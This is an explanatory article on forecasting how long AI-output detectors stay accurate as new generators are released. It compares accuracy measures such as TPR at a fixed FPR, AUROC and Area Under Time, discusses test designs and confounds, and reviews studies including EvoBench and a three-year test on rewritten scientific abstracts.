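# Forecasting how long AI-output detectors stay accurate

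## What AI-output detectors do and how their accuracy is measured

An AI-output detector estimates how likely it is that an AI model, called a generator, made a given text, image, video or recording. Publishers, schools and online platforms use detectors to screen more material than people could read or watch. In 2026 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran every submission to one of its tracks through a commercial detector and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, as Nakajima and Mizuno report in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026).

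Developers train a detector on the output of the generators that exist at the time. New generators come out later, often several in a year, and the detector has to classify material unlike anything in its training data. Forecasting how long it will stay accurate requires knowing what it computes and which measure of accuracy the forecast uses, because the common measures can give very different results for the same detector.

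### Four kinds of detector

The standard detector is a classifier, a neural network trained on labelled examples to give low scores to human-made material and high scores to AI-made material. Nakajima and Mizuno built theirs from scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, well before ChatGPT. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on 3,164 of these abstracts and one AI rewrite of each. The trained model gives each abstract a single score. To decide what score would mark an abstract as AI-written, they scored 5,000 further human abstracts and set the threshold so that only the top 1% reached it. Image classifiers work the same way, with pixels in place of words.

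Zero-shot detectors do without the labelled examples. They compute a statistic with an existing language model, which can assign a probability to any passage of text. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, started from the hypothesis that a model's own output sits near a local peak of that probability, so that changing a few words tends to lower it. Human text shows no such regular drop. Their method makes slight rewrites of the passage with a second model, scores the original and the rewrites, and takes the difference:

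d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Here x is the passage, x̃ is a rewrite of it, and p is the probability under the language model. The method divides d by the spread of the rewrites' scores and flags the passage if the result exceeds a threshold. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) uses the conditional probability of each token (a word or piece of a word), which avoids the repeated scoring. Binoculars, a related detector, compares the predictions of two language models.

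The weak point is the choice of p. Mitchell and colleagues mostly assumed access to the generator's own probabilities, but some generators, such as ChatGPT, did not provide them. The user then has to substitute an open model, and Adam, Cui and colleagues observe in *GPTZero* (2026) that the result depends on how closely that model resembles the closed one. Zero-shot detectors can therefore also lose accuracy over time, even though nobody trained them on any particular generator.

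A third option is to give the item to a general-purpose multimodal model, one that accepts images as well as text, and ask for a verdict in words. *READER* (2026) includes a prompt for text that tells the model to act as an expert in textual forensics, provides examples of both classes and a list of cues such as an unvarying tone and formulaic openings, and requests the answer "AI" or "HUMAN" with a few sentences of reasons. The reasons are useful to a human reviewer, but a verdict without a score gives the user no threshold to adjust. A list of cues also describes the generators in use when it was written.

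Commercial services offer one or more of these methods through a web page or a programming interface, where the customer submits a text and receives a label. Pangram labels a text as fully AI-generated, AI-assisted but not fully AI-generated, or fully human-written. GPTZero gives probabilities for "Human", "AI" and "Mixed", plus a score for each sentence. Adam and colleagues, most of whom work at GPTZero, explain that the "Mixed" class removes an ambiguity, because a score of 50% alone could mean either certainty that half the text is AI-made or an even chance that all of it is.

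Miss rates depend on how testers count the middle label, though. The research organisation Epoch AI counted "Mixed" as a miss when it tested the June 2026 versions of three services. Counting it as a catch would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on the hardest passages from 10.1% to 6.1%. Nakajima and Mizuno counted Pangram's middle label as a catch, so their miss rates are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

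Outsiders also know little about how these products work. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies, whereas Adam and colleagues describe a supervised neural network. The GPTZero team regularly generates new training text from popular models and retrains, so its service is a maintained detector rather than a frozen one, which is not updated after its first training. Vendors can make such changes without notice. On 30 September 2026, after Nakajima and Mizuno had finished their queries, Pangram retired the version they had tested.

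### Measures of accuracy

An invented example shows how the measures fit together. A detector scores 1,000 human-made items and 1,000 AI-made items from a generator whose output was in its training data. Later it scores another 1,000 AI-made items from a newly released generator. Its owner flags only the items in the high band.

| Score | Human-made | AI-made, known generator | AI-made, new generator |
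|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 10 | 900 | 150 |
| Middle | 90 | 80 | 750 |
| Low | 900 | 20 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall or sensitivity) is the share of AI-made items that the detector flags. For the known generator, it is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-made items that the detector flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The operating point is the threshold in use, which researchers usually name by its false positive rate, as in "TPR at 1% FPR". If the owner lowered the threshold to include the middle band, the TPR would rise to 98% and the FPR to 10%.

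The share of AI text that a detector flags means little without the share of human text it wrongly flags, and vice versa. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested an open-source classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 98% of the passages written by GPT-4.1, but also 95% of those written by humans.

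Separation, the TPR minus the FPR, makes this easy to see. Also called Youden's J, it is 0.03 for that classifier and 0.89 for the known generator in the table. A separation of zero means that a flag carries no information. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of human-made items that the detector correctly lets through, which is 94.5% for the known generator. It equals (1 + separation) / 2, so it gives the same information on a scale where guessing scores 50%. None of these figures accounts for the share of incoming material that is AI-made, which also affects how likely a flag is to be correct.

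AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI-made item scores above a randomly chosen human-made one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC for the known generator in the table is 0.98.

With the new generator, the FPR stays at 1% because neither the human-made items nor the threshold has changed. The TPR drops from 90% to 15%, separation from 0.89 to 0.14, and balanced accuracy from 94.5% to 57%. AUROC drops only from 0.98 to 0.90, because it measures how often an AI-made item outscores a human-made one, and most of the new items still outscore nine-tenths of the human-made ones. But the threshold is higher than the scores of 99% of the human-made items, so the detector misses an AI-made item that outscores only 95% of them.

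Nakajima and Mizuno ran four public detectors, without further training, on abstracts rewritten by 23 language models. The highest AUROC for any pairing of detector and model was 0.898, for the detector RADAR on rewrites by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. But at a 1% false positive rate, RADAR caught 17.0% of those rewrites.

Jabarian and Imas found a different version of the problem, in which a detector still ranks AI text above human text almost perfectly but gives it lower scores. They tested the commercial service Originality.ai on six genres of writing by several generators. For Claude Opus 4, its AUROC was at least 0.984 in every genre, but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed 37% of the passages, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among novel excerpts, Claude's scored much lower than Gemini's, but the human ones scored lower still, so the AUROC was 0.9999. At a threshold of 0.0032, which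 best separated human from AI-made novels, the service missed only 0.2% of Claude's excerpts and flagged 0.25% of the human ones.

An owner who knew about that slide could have repaired the detector by changing its threshold, with almost no increase in false flags. In the invented table, the same repair would raise the number of false flags from 10 to 100. AUROC gives some idea of what a detector might achieve after recalibration, but a user with a fixed threshold gets the TPR at that threshold, so a forecast for a detector in service must predict that TPR.

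The FPR is also easier to measure than the TPR. Measuring an FPR requires only text that is reliably human, and there is plenty from before ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. Measuring a TPR requires samples from each generator of interest, so every new release makes the last measurement incomplete. A very low FPR is also not evidence of a high TPR. On a benchmark of non-English AI text, Pangram caught 70.8%.

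### Why training on one generator need not carry over

A classifier is trained on two sets of examples, one AI-made and one not, and learns whatever features tell them apart. If all the AI-made examples come from one generator, those features will largely be specific to that generator, such as the words it uses most often or the texture it leaves in an image, and a new generator may not share them. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes standard image classifiers as memorising the fingerprints of the models in the training set.

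Some of the features a classifier uses may have nothing to do with AI. Xu and colleagues describe DIRE, an image detector that at first looked robust. Its real training images were compressed JPEG files and its generated ones were PNG files, and later work found that the detector relied heavily on compression traces.

A detector trained on one model's output sometimes works almost perfectly on another's, but a shared vendor is evidently a poor guide to whether it will. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, at a 1% false positive rate, a detector trained on the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a model from a different company. A detector trained on OpenAI's GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, from the same company.

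### Two early detectors

*CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a conference in 2020, reports the best-known optimistic result about transfer. The researchers asked whether one classifier could recognise images from any convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual building block of image generators at the time. They trained it on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a single generator, ProGAN. They randomly blurred and compressed some of the training images, which helped a great deal with most unfamiliar generators. They then tested the classifier on ten other generators and on StyleGAN2, which came out after they had first written the paper.

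They scored the results by average precision, which like AUROC measures ranking and needs no threshold. StyleGAN2 scored 99.1 out of 100, and the ten others ranged from 70.5 to 99.6. Accuracy at the threshold learned in training was much lower. On a set of face-swapped images, average precision was 89.0 but accuracy was 53.5%, barely better than guessing, although the best possible threshold would have given 80.7%. So "easy to spot" described how well the classifier ranked images, and someone using it as trained would have seen more errors than the phrase suggests.

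Wang and colleagues wrote "for now" because future generators might be harder to detect. ProGAN and several of the other generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns by competing with a second network, the discriminator, that sorts its images from real ones. Wang and colleagues noted that the generator did not win this contest in any current GAN. They warned that if one did, synthetic images could suddenly become impossible to tell from real ones. They expected detectors to work on future generators only as long as these used similar building blocks.

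Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) were already less hopeful, concluding in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* that detectors of this type were not yet robust enough for real-world use. Detectors later ran into a different problem from the one Wang and colleagues had feared. According to Xu and colleagues, classifiers trained on GAN images often fail on images from diffusion models, a later family of generators, yet a classifier trained on a given model's images still recognises them almost perfectly. The new images still had detectable traces, but not the ones the old detectors relied on.

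OpenAI's text classifier was available for a shorter time. OpenAI launched it on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. It was trained on pairs of human-written and AI-written texts on the same topics, with the AI texts drawn from a variety of models. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) reports a TPR of 26% and an FPR of 9% on a "challenge set" of English texts. At those rates, the classifier would correctly flag 260 of 1,000 AI-written texts and wrongly flag 90 of 1,000 human-written ones, which gives a separation of 0.17 and a balanced accuracy of 58.5%. OpenAI advised against using it as a primary decision-making tool and called it very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters.

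By 20 July 2023, OpenAI had withdrawn the classifier "due to its low rate of accuracy". The rates published at launch were already poor, and OpenAI published no new ones with the withdrawal, so the withdrawal does not show that newer models had made the detector less accurate. At launch, OpenAI had described the classifier as "significantly more reliable on text from more recent AI systems" than its previous one, which hints that detectors may need replacing as new models appear.

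## Defining shelf life and designing a fair test of it

Shelf life is the time, or the number of new model releases, for which a detector stays above a stated true positive rate at a stated false positive rate. It differs from time in service, which was less than six months for OpenAI's text classifier. Shelf life depends on several choices, including those two rates, and a forecaster who makes these choices after seeing the results can make the same detector look durable or short-lived.

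### Choices to make before measuring

The forecaster needs a failure line, for example a TPR below 80% at a 1% FPR, and has to decide which material the TPR covers. The detector in the invented table above caught 90% of the known generator's items but only 15% of the new one's. If the TPR covers only the new generator's items, the detector fails on the day that generator is released. If it covers all AI-made material in circulation, the detector fails only once the new generator produces more than about 13% of that material. The overall TPR may suit a platform that wants to know how much AI-made material it catches in total, but it depends on both the detector's weakness and the new generator's popularity, which has to be forecast separately.

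The sample also has to be large enough to show whether the detector still meets the accuracy standard. With 100 AI-made items, a measured TPR of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Measuring the FPR takes an even larger sample, because a detector that flags none of 100 human-made items could still have an FPR of 3%.

Shelf life can be measured in calendar months or in releases of new generators. Months suit a budget or a contract, but releases do not come at a steady rate. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) sorts 36 image generators by release date into batches of four. One batch runs from September to November 2021, and another from July 2023 to August 2024. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend counting the versions released since a detector's last validation, because the losses they measured came at a few releases and did not build up steadily with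 age. Counting releases requires a rule about which ones qualify. Nakajima and Mizuno left out the lighter models that vendors release alongside their main ones, and including these could have lengthened a detector's shelf life in releases without any change to the detector.

The forecast must also specify whether the detector is frozen or maintained, because vendors can update commercial detectors between tests. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test on 100 human abstracts and AI-written counterparts from several models. In March 2026, shortly after the release of GPT-5.4, Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of that model's abstracts fully human-written. In May, Pangram 3.3.2 did much better, presumably because the vendor had added new training data. Averaging the two results would mix the performance of a detector that had not yet caught up with the effect of the vendor's maintenance, so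 a tester has to record the version and date of every query.

### Test designs

The simplest design is to freeze a detector and run it on the output of each later generator, in order of release. This measures that detector's shelf life directly, but it doesn't show how well a detector would hold up if its owner retrained it. The result can also depend heavily on which generator the detector was trained on, so a careful tester freezes detectors at several dates.

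For a maintained detector, testers can train on everything released up to a certain date, test on the next releases, then move the date forward and repeat, as AI-GenBench does. This measures how much accuracy the owner loses between a release and the next retraining. But each round starts with a newly trained detector, so the test does not show how many releases a detector would stay accurate for without retraining. The size of the training set also matters. Nakajima and Mizuno kept it constant by using one AI rewrite per abstract however many versions were available, so a detector trained on more versions did not also have more data.

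Leaving one generator out of the training set is a weaker test. For *LLMTrace*, a collection of English and Russian texts, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) removed the output of all of Meta's Llama models from a detector's training data. The detector's TPR on Llama 3.3 at a 1% FPR barely changed, from 93.4% to 93.2%. This is good evidence that detection can carry over between model families. But the remaining training data included newer models such as Qwen3, so the result does not show how a detector would have done on the day Llama 3.3 came out.

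A full matrix trains one detector on each generator version and tests every detector on every version. With 23 versions, as in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, that makes 529 pairs. The matrix shows whether detectors trained on new versions also miss old ones. If they do, the explanation cannot simply be that newer generators are harder to detect. However, each detector is trained on only one generator, whereas a typical commercial detector is trained on many, so a matrix can overstate how often detectors would fail in use.

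The remaining option is to collect dated material from public platforms. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) ran existing detectors on images from X posts that users had annotated as misleading, and grouped the images by post date. Such a sample has the mix of generators, subjects and compression found in practice. But the tester does not know which generator made each image, so they cannot tie a fall in TPR to a particular release.

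Platform material is also hard to label reliably. Chrysidis and colleagues derived their labels from the users' notes, using keywords and a vision-language model, and a manual check agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels for images. Even a perfect detector would therefore appear to miss some images, and an increase in labelling errors over time would look like decay. The sample also omits images that nobody challenged, which may be harder to detect.

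### Area Under Time

Each of these tests can produce a long series of scores. Malware researchers, whose classifiers also face a constant supply of new material, often reduce such a series to one number called Area Under Time (AUT). Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, introduced it for classifiers that separate malicious Android apps from harmless ones:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

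Here f is a measure of accuracy, xₖ is the k-th test period and N is the number of periods. Each term in the sum averages two neighbouring scores, which gives the area of one strip under the curve. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. Pendlebury and colleagues advise scoring each period only on its own items, because a running total smooths out changes.

Take two invented frozen detectors, with their TPR at a 1% FPR over five quarters:

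| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Detector B | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

For detector A, the four strips are 0.95, 0.95, 0.625 and 0.275. They add up to 2.80, and dividing by 4 gives an AUT of 0.70. For detector B, the strips are 0.865, 0.75, 0.685 and 0.50, which have the same total and so give the same AUT. Yet with a failure line at 80%, A lasts three quarters and B lasts one quarter. With the line at 50%, A still lasts three quarters but B lasts four. AUT does not distinguish a sudden collapse from a gradual slide, and an owner cannot use it to decide when to replace the detector.

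AUT also depends on the length of the test. Over the first three quarters alone, A has an AUT of 0.95. An extended version of the malware study, *TESSERACT* (2024), compares two classifiers, Drebin and DeepDrebin. Their AUTs over 48 months were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.49, but DeepDrebin was ahead in the second year (0.55 to Drebin's 0.51) and behind in the third (0.35 to Drebin's 0.39). The paper therefore suggests calculating AUT over shorter windows as well. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) adds a separate measure of whether performance is falling and how fast.

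Another problem with AUT is that it counts every period equally, however few items the period contains. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, gives the example of a score of 0 on 2 samples followed by 0.8 on 100 samples. The AUT is 0.40, but weighting by the number of samples gives 0.78. This weighting could do harm when testing AI-output detectors, because a new generator may account for few items at first and the weighting would hide the failure the forecaster is looking for. Collecting more of the new generator's output is a better remedy.

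The starting date of a test can matter as much as the choice of detector. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) call this problem "temporal luck" in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. They trained malware classifiers on one year's apps and tested them on the next year's. On one dataset, the classifier MalScan had AUTs of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.53 in the first three rounds and 0.83 in the fourth. Another classifier, Drebin, beat it in the first three rounds but not in the fourth, so someone who ran only the fourth would have picked the classifier that did worse in the other three. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several starting dates. MalScan had a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.16, while Drebin had a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

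All these malware results use F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. F1 changes with the proportion of malicious items, even when the classifier stays the same. In one of Pendlebury and colleagues' tests, the same classifier scored 0.45 when malware made up 10% of the apps and 0.94 when it made up 90%. The TPR at a fixed FPR is therefore a better choice of f for a shelf-life test.

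### What else can look like decay

A lower score on newer material is evidence of decay only if little besides the generator has changed, and subject matter and prompts often change too. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, separated these factors by generating texts with seven language models, six kinds of prompt and four types of source material, such as news and product reviews. They trained a detector on each combination and then changed one factor at a time. The detectors were nearly perfect under their training conditions but substantially less accurate outside them. Accuracy could therefore drop sharply between a 2023 benchmark of news articles and a 2026 benchmark of product reviews even if the same model generated the text in both.

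File processing can have a similar effect. AI-GenBench puts test images through up to three rounds of JPEG compression, under the same rules for every detector. Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, argue that results often depend less on a detector's core design than on details such as preprocessing. For text, Nakajima and Mizuno converted curved quotation marks, dashes and other typography to plain characters, which changed 46% of the AI rewrites but only 17% of the human abstracts. Without that step, a detector could have learned to recognise the typography.

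The human-made material needs the same care. Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on harmless apps from one group of app markets and malware from another, and it reached an F1 of 0.90. When they swapped the markets in the test data, F1 fell to 0.08, because the classifier had largely learned to tell the markets apart. Pendlebury and colleagues warn of the same effect when the two classes come from different periods. This is common with AI-output detectors, because text written before ChatGPT is the safest to count as human, while the AI text is newer. One check is to alter clues to a text's date and see whether the detector's verdict changes. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that replacing every year mentioned in a document with 2026 did not change the verdicts of frontier models used as detectors.

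A dataset's publication date is a poor substitute for the release dates of the generators that produced its text. LLMTrace, for example, was published in 2025 but contains text from GPT-3.5. Malware researchers have the same problem. Chow and colleagues found that the dates on which apps first reached VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had little in common with the dates on which they appeared in Google's app store. They also note that old malware keeps circulating for years. Old generators stay in use too, so posts collected in 2026 may come from generators released years earlier.

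Leakage, where test items or close relatives of them end up in the training data, inflates scores. Pendlebury and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.91 for one classifier when they split apps at random and 0.58 when they trained only on earlier apps. Even splitting by date may not prevent leakage if a detector's developer has trained on a public benchmark. Older test items have had more chances to leak, so leakage can raise the scores on older items and create a false decline over time. Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge that the general-purpose models they tested may have been trained on some of their test images.

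Using only items newer than the detector avoids this but makes the labels harder to establish. *Frontier models need only one text* tests five detectors on 1,000 news articles from 10 and 11 November 2026, after all five detectors had been released. The reference labels came from another detector, Pangram 4.1, so the test measured agreement with Pangram, which may be wrong.

Resetting a threshold after the fact hides decay. The Originality.ai results above show how many misses a threshold fitted to the test items can remove. Pendlebury and colleagues require testers to treat the labels of test items as unknown when they tune a classifier. For a shelf-life test, that rules out picking the best threshold for each new generator. Recalibrating on separate human-made material is fair, because a detector's owner could do it without any output from the new generator, but the tester should report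 it as maintenance.

### The rising trend in LLMTrace

Tolstykh and colleagues' work on LLMTrace shows how a trend over time can come from something other than time. They trained two detectors, one based on the language model Mistral-7B and the other on the smaller mmBERT, to mark the AI-written passages in partly human-written texts. They calculated each detector's F1 on each generator and fitted a straight line to these scores against the generators' release dates. For the Mistral-based detector, F1 rose by 0.109 a year across 29 generators (R² = 0.40, p = 0.00024).

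Taken at face value, this means newer generators are easier to detect. It also gives an impossible forecast, because the detector's F1 on leading closed models was already 0.83, and two more years at that rate would take it above the maximum of 1.

Tolstykh and colleagues reject that reading. The oldest generators in the test, such as ruGPT from 2022 and llama-7b from early 2023, were small open models rare in the training data, while newer ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that data well. F1 was 0.475 for generators with up to 8 billion parameters and at least 0.83 for every other size group. The small models produced only 32 of the 4,716 test texts, but the regression used one point per generator regardless of how many texts it had produced, so those few texts could change the slope substantially. For the mmBERT-based detector, the slope was 0.045 a year and not statistically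 significant (p = 0.25).

Their explanation is plausible but unproven, since the test set did not let them separate release date from the other factors. For a cleaner test, they suggest comparing generators of similar size and openness from different dates. Similar amounts of training text from each would also help.

The same mechanism can make accuracy fall from older generators to newer ones. A detector trained mostly on output from 2023 would probably do worse on generators from 2026. That drop would matter to the detector's owner, but it would not show that the newer generators were harder to detect, because a detector trained on their output might do just as well on them as the first did on output from 2023.

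Even a cleaner version of this regression would not give a shelf life, because its F1 measures how well a detector finds passages within a text, with no fixed FPR. The score also excludes any passage that the detector splits in two or merges with its neighbour.

### A checklist for claims of decay

- **Measure:** Is there a TPR at a stated FPR for each release, or only an average, an F1 or an AUROC?
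- **Threshold:** Did the testers set it without using the new generator's output?
- **Detector:** Was it frozen or maintained, and which version did they test on which date?
- **Dates:** Do they refer to the release of the generator, the publication of the dataset or the posting of the item?
- **Comparability:** Are subjects, prompts and file processing the same for old and new generators, and for human-made material?
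- **Leakage:** Could the detector have trained on the older test items?
- **Coverage:** How many items came from each generator, in training and in the test?
- **Repetition:** Does the decline appear with other starting dates and other detectors?

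## The record for text

Detector companies have long maintained that their products also work on language models absent from the training data. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) makes this claim for Pangram. *Does Pangram detect Meta's Llama 4?* (Emi, 2025) reports a spot check run in April 2025, on the day Meta released Llama 4, using a version of Pangram that had trained on Llama 2 and 3 but not on Llama 4. Testing before retraining is the right design, but the check used only 11 prompts. With one text per prompt, even a perfect score would be consistent with a true positive rate as low as 76%. There are no figures for OpenAI's withdrawn classifier on successive models either, so the useful record starts with the larger tests of 2025.

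### EvoBench

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 detection methods, nine of them zero-shot, on text from 29 versions of seven model families. Most of the versions were vendors' own releases, such as four dated versions of GPT-4. Developers made the rest from Llama 2 by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or pruning it (removing parts of the network). For each version, the researchers generated 150 texts in each of five categories, including news, stories and paraphrased social media posts, and compared them with 150 human-written ones.

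They summarise each detector's results with a measure called Evolving Model Generalization (EMG). It starts from a base version in each family, the one most common in earlier benchmarks. For every other version, they subtract the AUROC on the base version from the AUROC on that version, and then combine the differences:

EMG = 100 × μ / (σ + 1)

Here μ is the mean of the differences and σ is their standard deviation. For example, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.80 on the base version in the GPT-4o family, and its AUROC on the four other versions differed from that by −0.026, −0.065, −0.058 and +0.003. The mean of these differences is −0.037 and their standard deviation is 0.027, which gives an EMG of −3.6.

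Because σ is tiny compared with 1, EMG is roughly the average change in AUROC, in percentage points. A larger σ moves a negative score closer to zero, so of two detectors with the same average loss, the more erratic one scores better. EMG also does not depend on the order in which the models were released. Fast-DetectGPT's EMG for Claude Haiku is −13.2, about half of the actual fall between the two Haiku versions. The calculation apparently includes Claude 3 Opus, a larger model dated a week earlier than the base version.

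The AUROCs themselves are more informative. These are Fast-DetectGPT's averages over the five categories:

| Family | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.78 (June 2023) | 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 (April 2024) |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 (May 2024) | 0.77, 0.73, 0.74 (web version at the time of the study) |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.85 (February 2024) | 0.86, 0.76 (October 2024) |
| Claude Haiku | 0.91 (March 2024) | 0.65 (October 2024) |
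| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.80 (Qwen1.5) | 0.82, 0.83 (Qwen2.5) |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.89 (Llama 3.1) | 0.88 (Llama 3.3) |

Detection got much worse only for the October 2024 versions of the two Claude models. It barely changed for GPT-4 and Llama, and Qwen became slightly easier to detect. The loss on Haiku also varied greatly with the kind of text. AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.84 on news but from 0.75 to 0.39 on paraphrased social media posts, where human posts now received higher AI scores than Haiku's more often than not.

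The same release barely affected another detector, the classifier RADAR, whose score on Haiku fell from 0.84 to 0.82. All 14 methods had a negative EMG for the Haiku family, but 12 of them had a positive EMG for Llama 3. The Llama 3 results are weaker evidence of durability than they appear, because the later versions include models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which Fast-DetectGPT detected more easily than the 8-billion-parameter base version.

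Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For zero-shot detectors, they switched to a pruned language model for computing the probabilities, hoping to keep only features that related generators share. On variants of Llama 2, this raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.90. The whole gain came from the pruned variants (0.68 to 0.89), while the score on the fine-tuned ones fell slightly (0.94 to 0.92). The new scoring model, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, belongs to the same series as the pruned variants in the test, so much of the improvement may reflect a closer match between scoring model and generator. A detector's owner has no such closely related model to use when a vendor releases a new closed model.

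Yu and colleagues added text from the first version of a model family to the classifiers' training data, then tested the classifiers on later versions. The AUROC of one classifier, Text Fluoroscopy, rose by about 0.05 on later versions of GPT-4, but by less than 0.02 on later versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. They recommend this method as a way to retrain less often, though it can only work while later versions still resemble the first.

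All these results are AUROCs, which measure how well a detector ranks AI text above human text. Some releases made that ranking worse, but AUROC doesn't measure how many AI texts a user with a fixed threshold would have missed.

### Three years of rewritten abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno set the false positive rate at 1%. They took 4,000 abstracts from *PNAS*, a multidisciplinary journal, and had 23 model versions rewrite each one. The versions dated from June 2023 to August 2026, and 14 came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta. Each model first reduced the abstract to a list of key points and then expanded the list into a new abstract, so the model supplied the wording for content that came from a person.

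The study trained detectors under four maintenance scenarios that differed only in the source of the AI-written training texts. All of these texts came from the same vendor as the version under test. The results are averages over ten random splits of the abstracts into training and test sets.

| Scenario | Source of AI-written training texts | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | The version under test | Median 99.9% over 23 versions |
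| Past and current versions | That version and all earlier ones | Median 99.3% over 23 versions |
| Past versions only | Earlier versions alone | 85.5% or more for 18 of 20 versions; 26.6% for GPT-5; 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Frozen | The vendor's earliest version | At most 0.6% from GPT-5 onward when frozen at GPT-4; 86% for Qwen3.8 when frozen at Qwen2.5 |

The "past versions only" scenario most closely matches the situation of a maintained detector on the day a new model comes out. It covers 20 versions, excluding the earliest from each vendor because it has no predecessor. For 18 of them, being one release behind reduced detection only slightly, with a median TPR of 95.4%. The other two each caused a collapse, meaning that TPR fell below one half at the stated FPR across a single release transition. They were GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model (one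 whose parameters anyone can download) that Meta released in August 2026.

Training on a wider range of text would not have prevented the collapse at GPT-5. A detector trained on all 11 earlier versions, from all three vendors, caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites. A major technical change was not a reliable warning either. Meta's Llama 4 introduced a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only part of the network for each token, and the past-only detector still caught 99.2% of its rewrites. If Emi's spot check of Pangram on Llama 4 went well, the reason may be that Llama 4 was an easy transition. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the two versions whose word frequencies differed most from those of their nearest predecessors.

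Detection fell sharply at GPT-5 but recovered quickly once that model's text entered the training set. The past-only detector for GPT-5.1, the next release, caught 85.5% of GPT-5.1's rewrites, although only about one in seven of the detector's AI-written training texts came from GPT-5.

Age alone is a poor basis for forecasting a frozen detector's accuracy. GPT-5 came out 26 months after the GPT-4 version in the study, and Qwen3.8 came out 23 months after Qwen2.5. Over these similar periods, one detector became useless while the other still caught most rewrites. A frozen detector also sometimes did better on a later version than on an earlier one, so its owner could not safely estimate its score on an untested version from its scores on the versions before and after it.

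Detectors trained on newer models also failed on older ones. The detectors trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of versions from the same vendor with different release dates. In 47 pairs, the earlier version's detector had a TPR below 50% on the later version, and in 41 pairs, the later version's detector had a TPR below 50% on the earlier one. Newer models are therefore not simply harder to detect. Because detectors can fail on older models, an owner who replaces the old training texts with new ones may stop catching text from models that people still use.

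### Public detectors and other checks

The four public detectors in the study did badly throughout. Their median true positive rates over the 23 versions were 0.1% for OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, 0.5% for RADAR, 2.5% for Binoculars and 4.3% for Fast-DetectGPT. The best single result was 30.3%, for Binoculars on Llama 4 Maverick.

These figures are poor evidence of ageing. Fast-DetectGPT caught only 0.1% of the rewrites by GPT-4, the oldest model in the study, so it had almost no accuracy to lose on this task. It caught 4.5% of those by GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest. The GPT-2 detector, a frozen classifier from 2019, may well have aged, but it scored near zero on every version in the study, so we can't tell from these scores when that happened.

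Nakajima and Mizuno checked whether the two collapses depended on their choice of threshold, detector or prompt. For the prompts, they repeated the test with 500 abstracts and two simpler instructions, one asking for a rewrite in academic language and the other for better clarity and coherence. They also ran the original prompt on 500 abstracts for comparison. The table gives the TPR of detectors trained on past versions only:

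| Test | GPT-5 | Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, 1% FPR | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| 0.5% FPR | 19.0% | 2.2% |
| 5% FPR | 57.9% | 14.0% |
| Word-frequency detector, 1% FPR | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Original prompt, 500 abstracts, 1% FPR | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Academic-language prompt, 500 abstracts, 1% FPR | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| Clarity prompt, 500 abstracts, 1% FPR | 7.9% | 7.1% |

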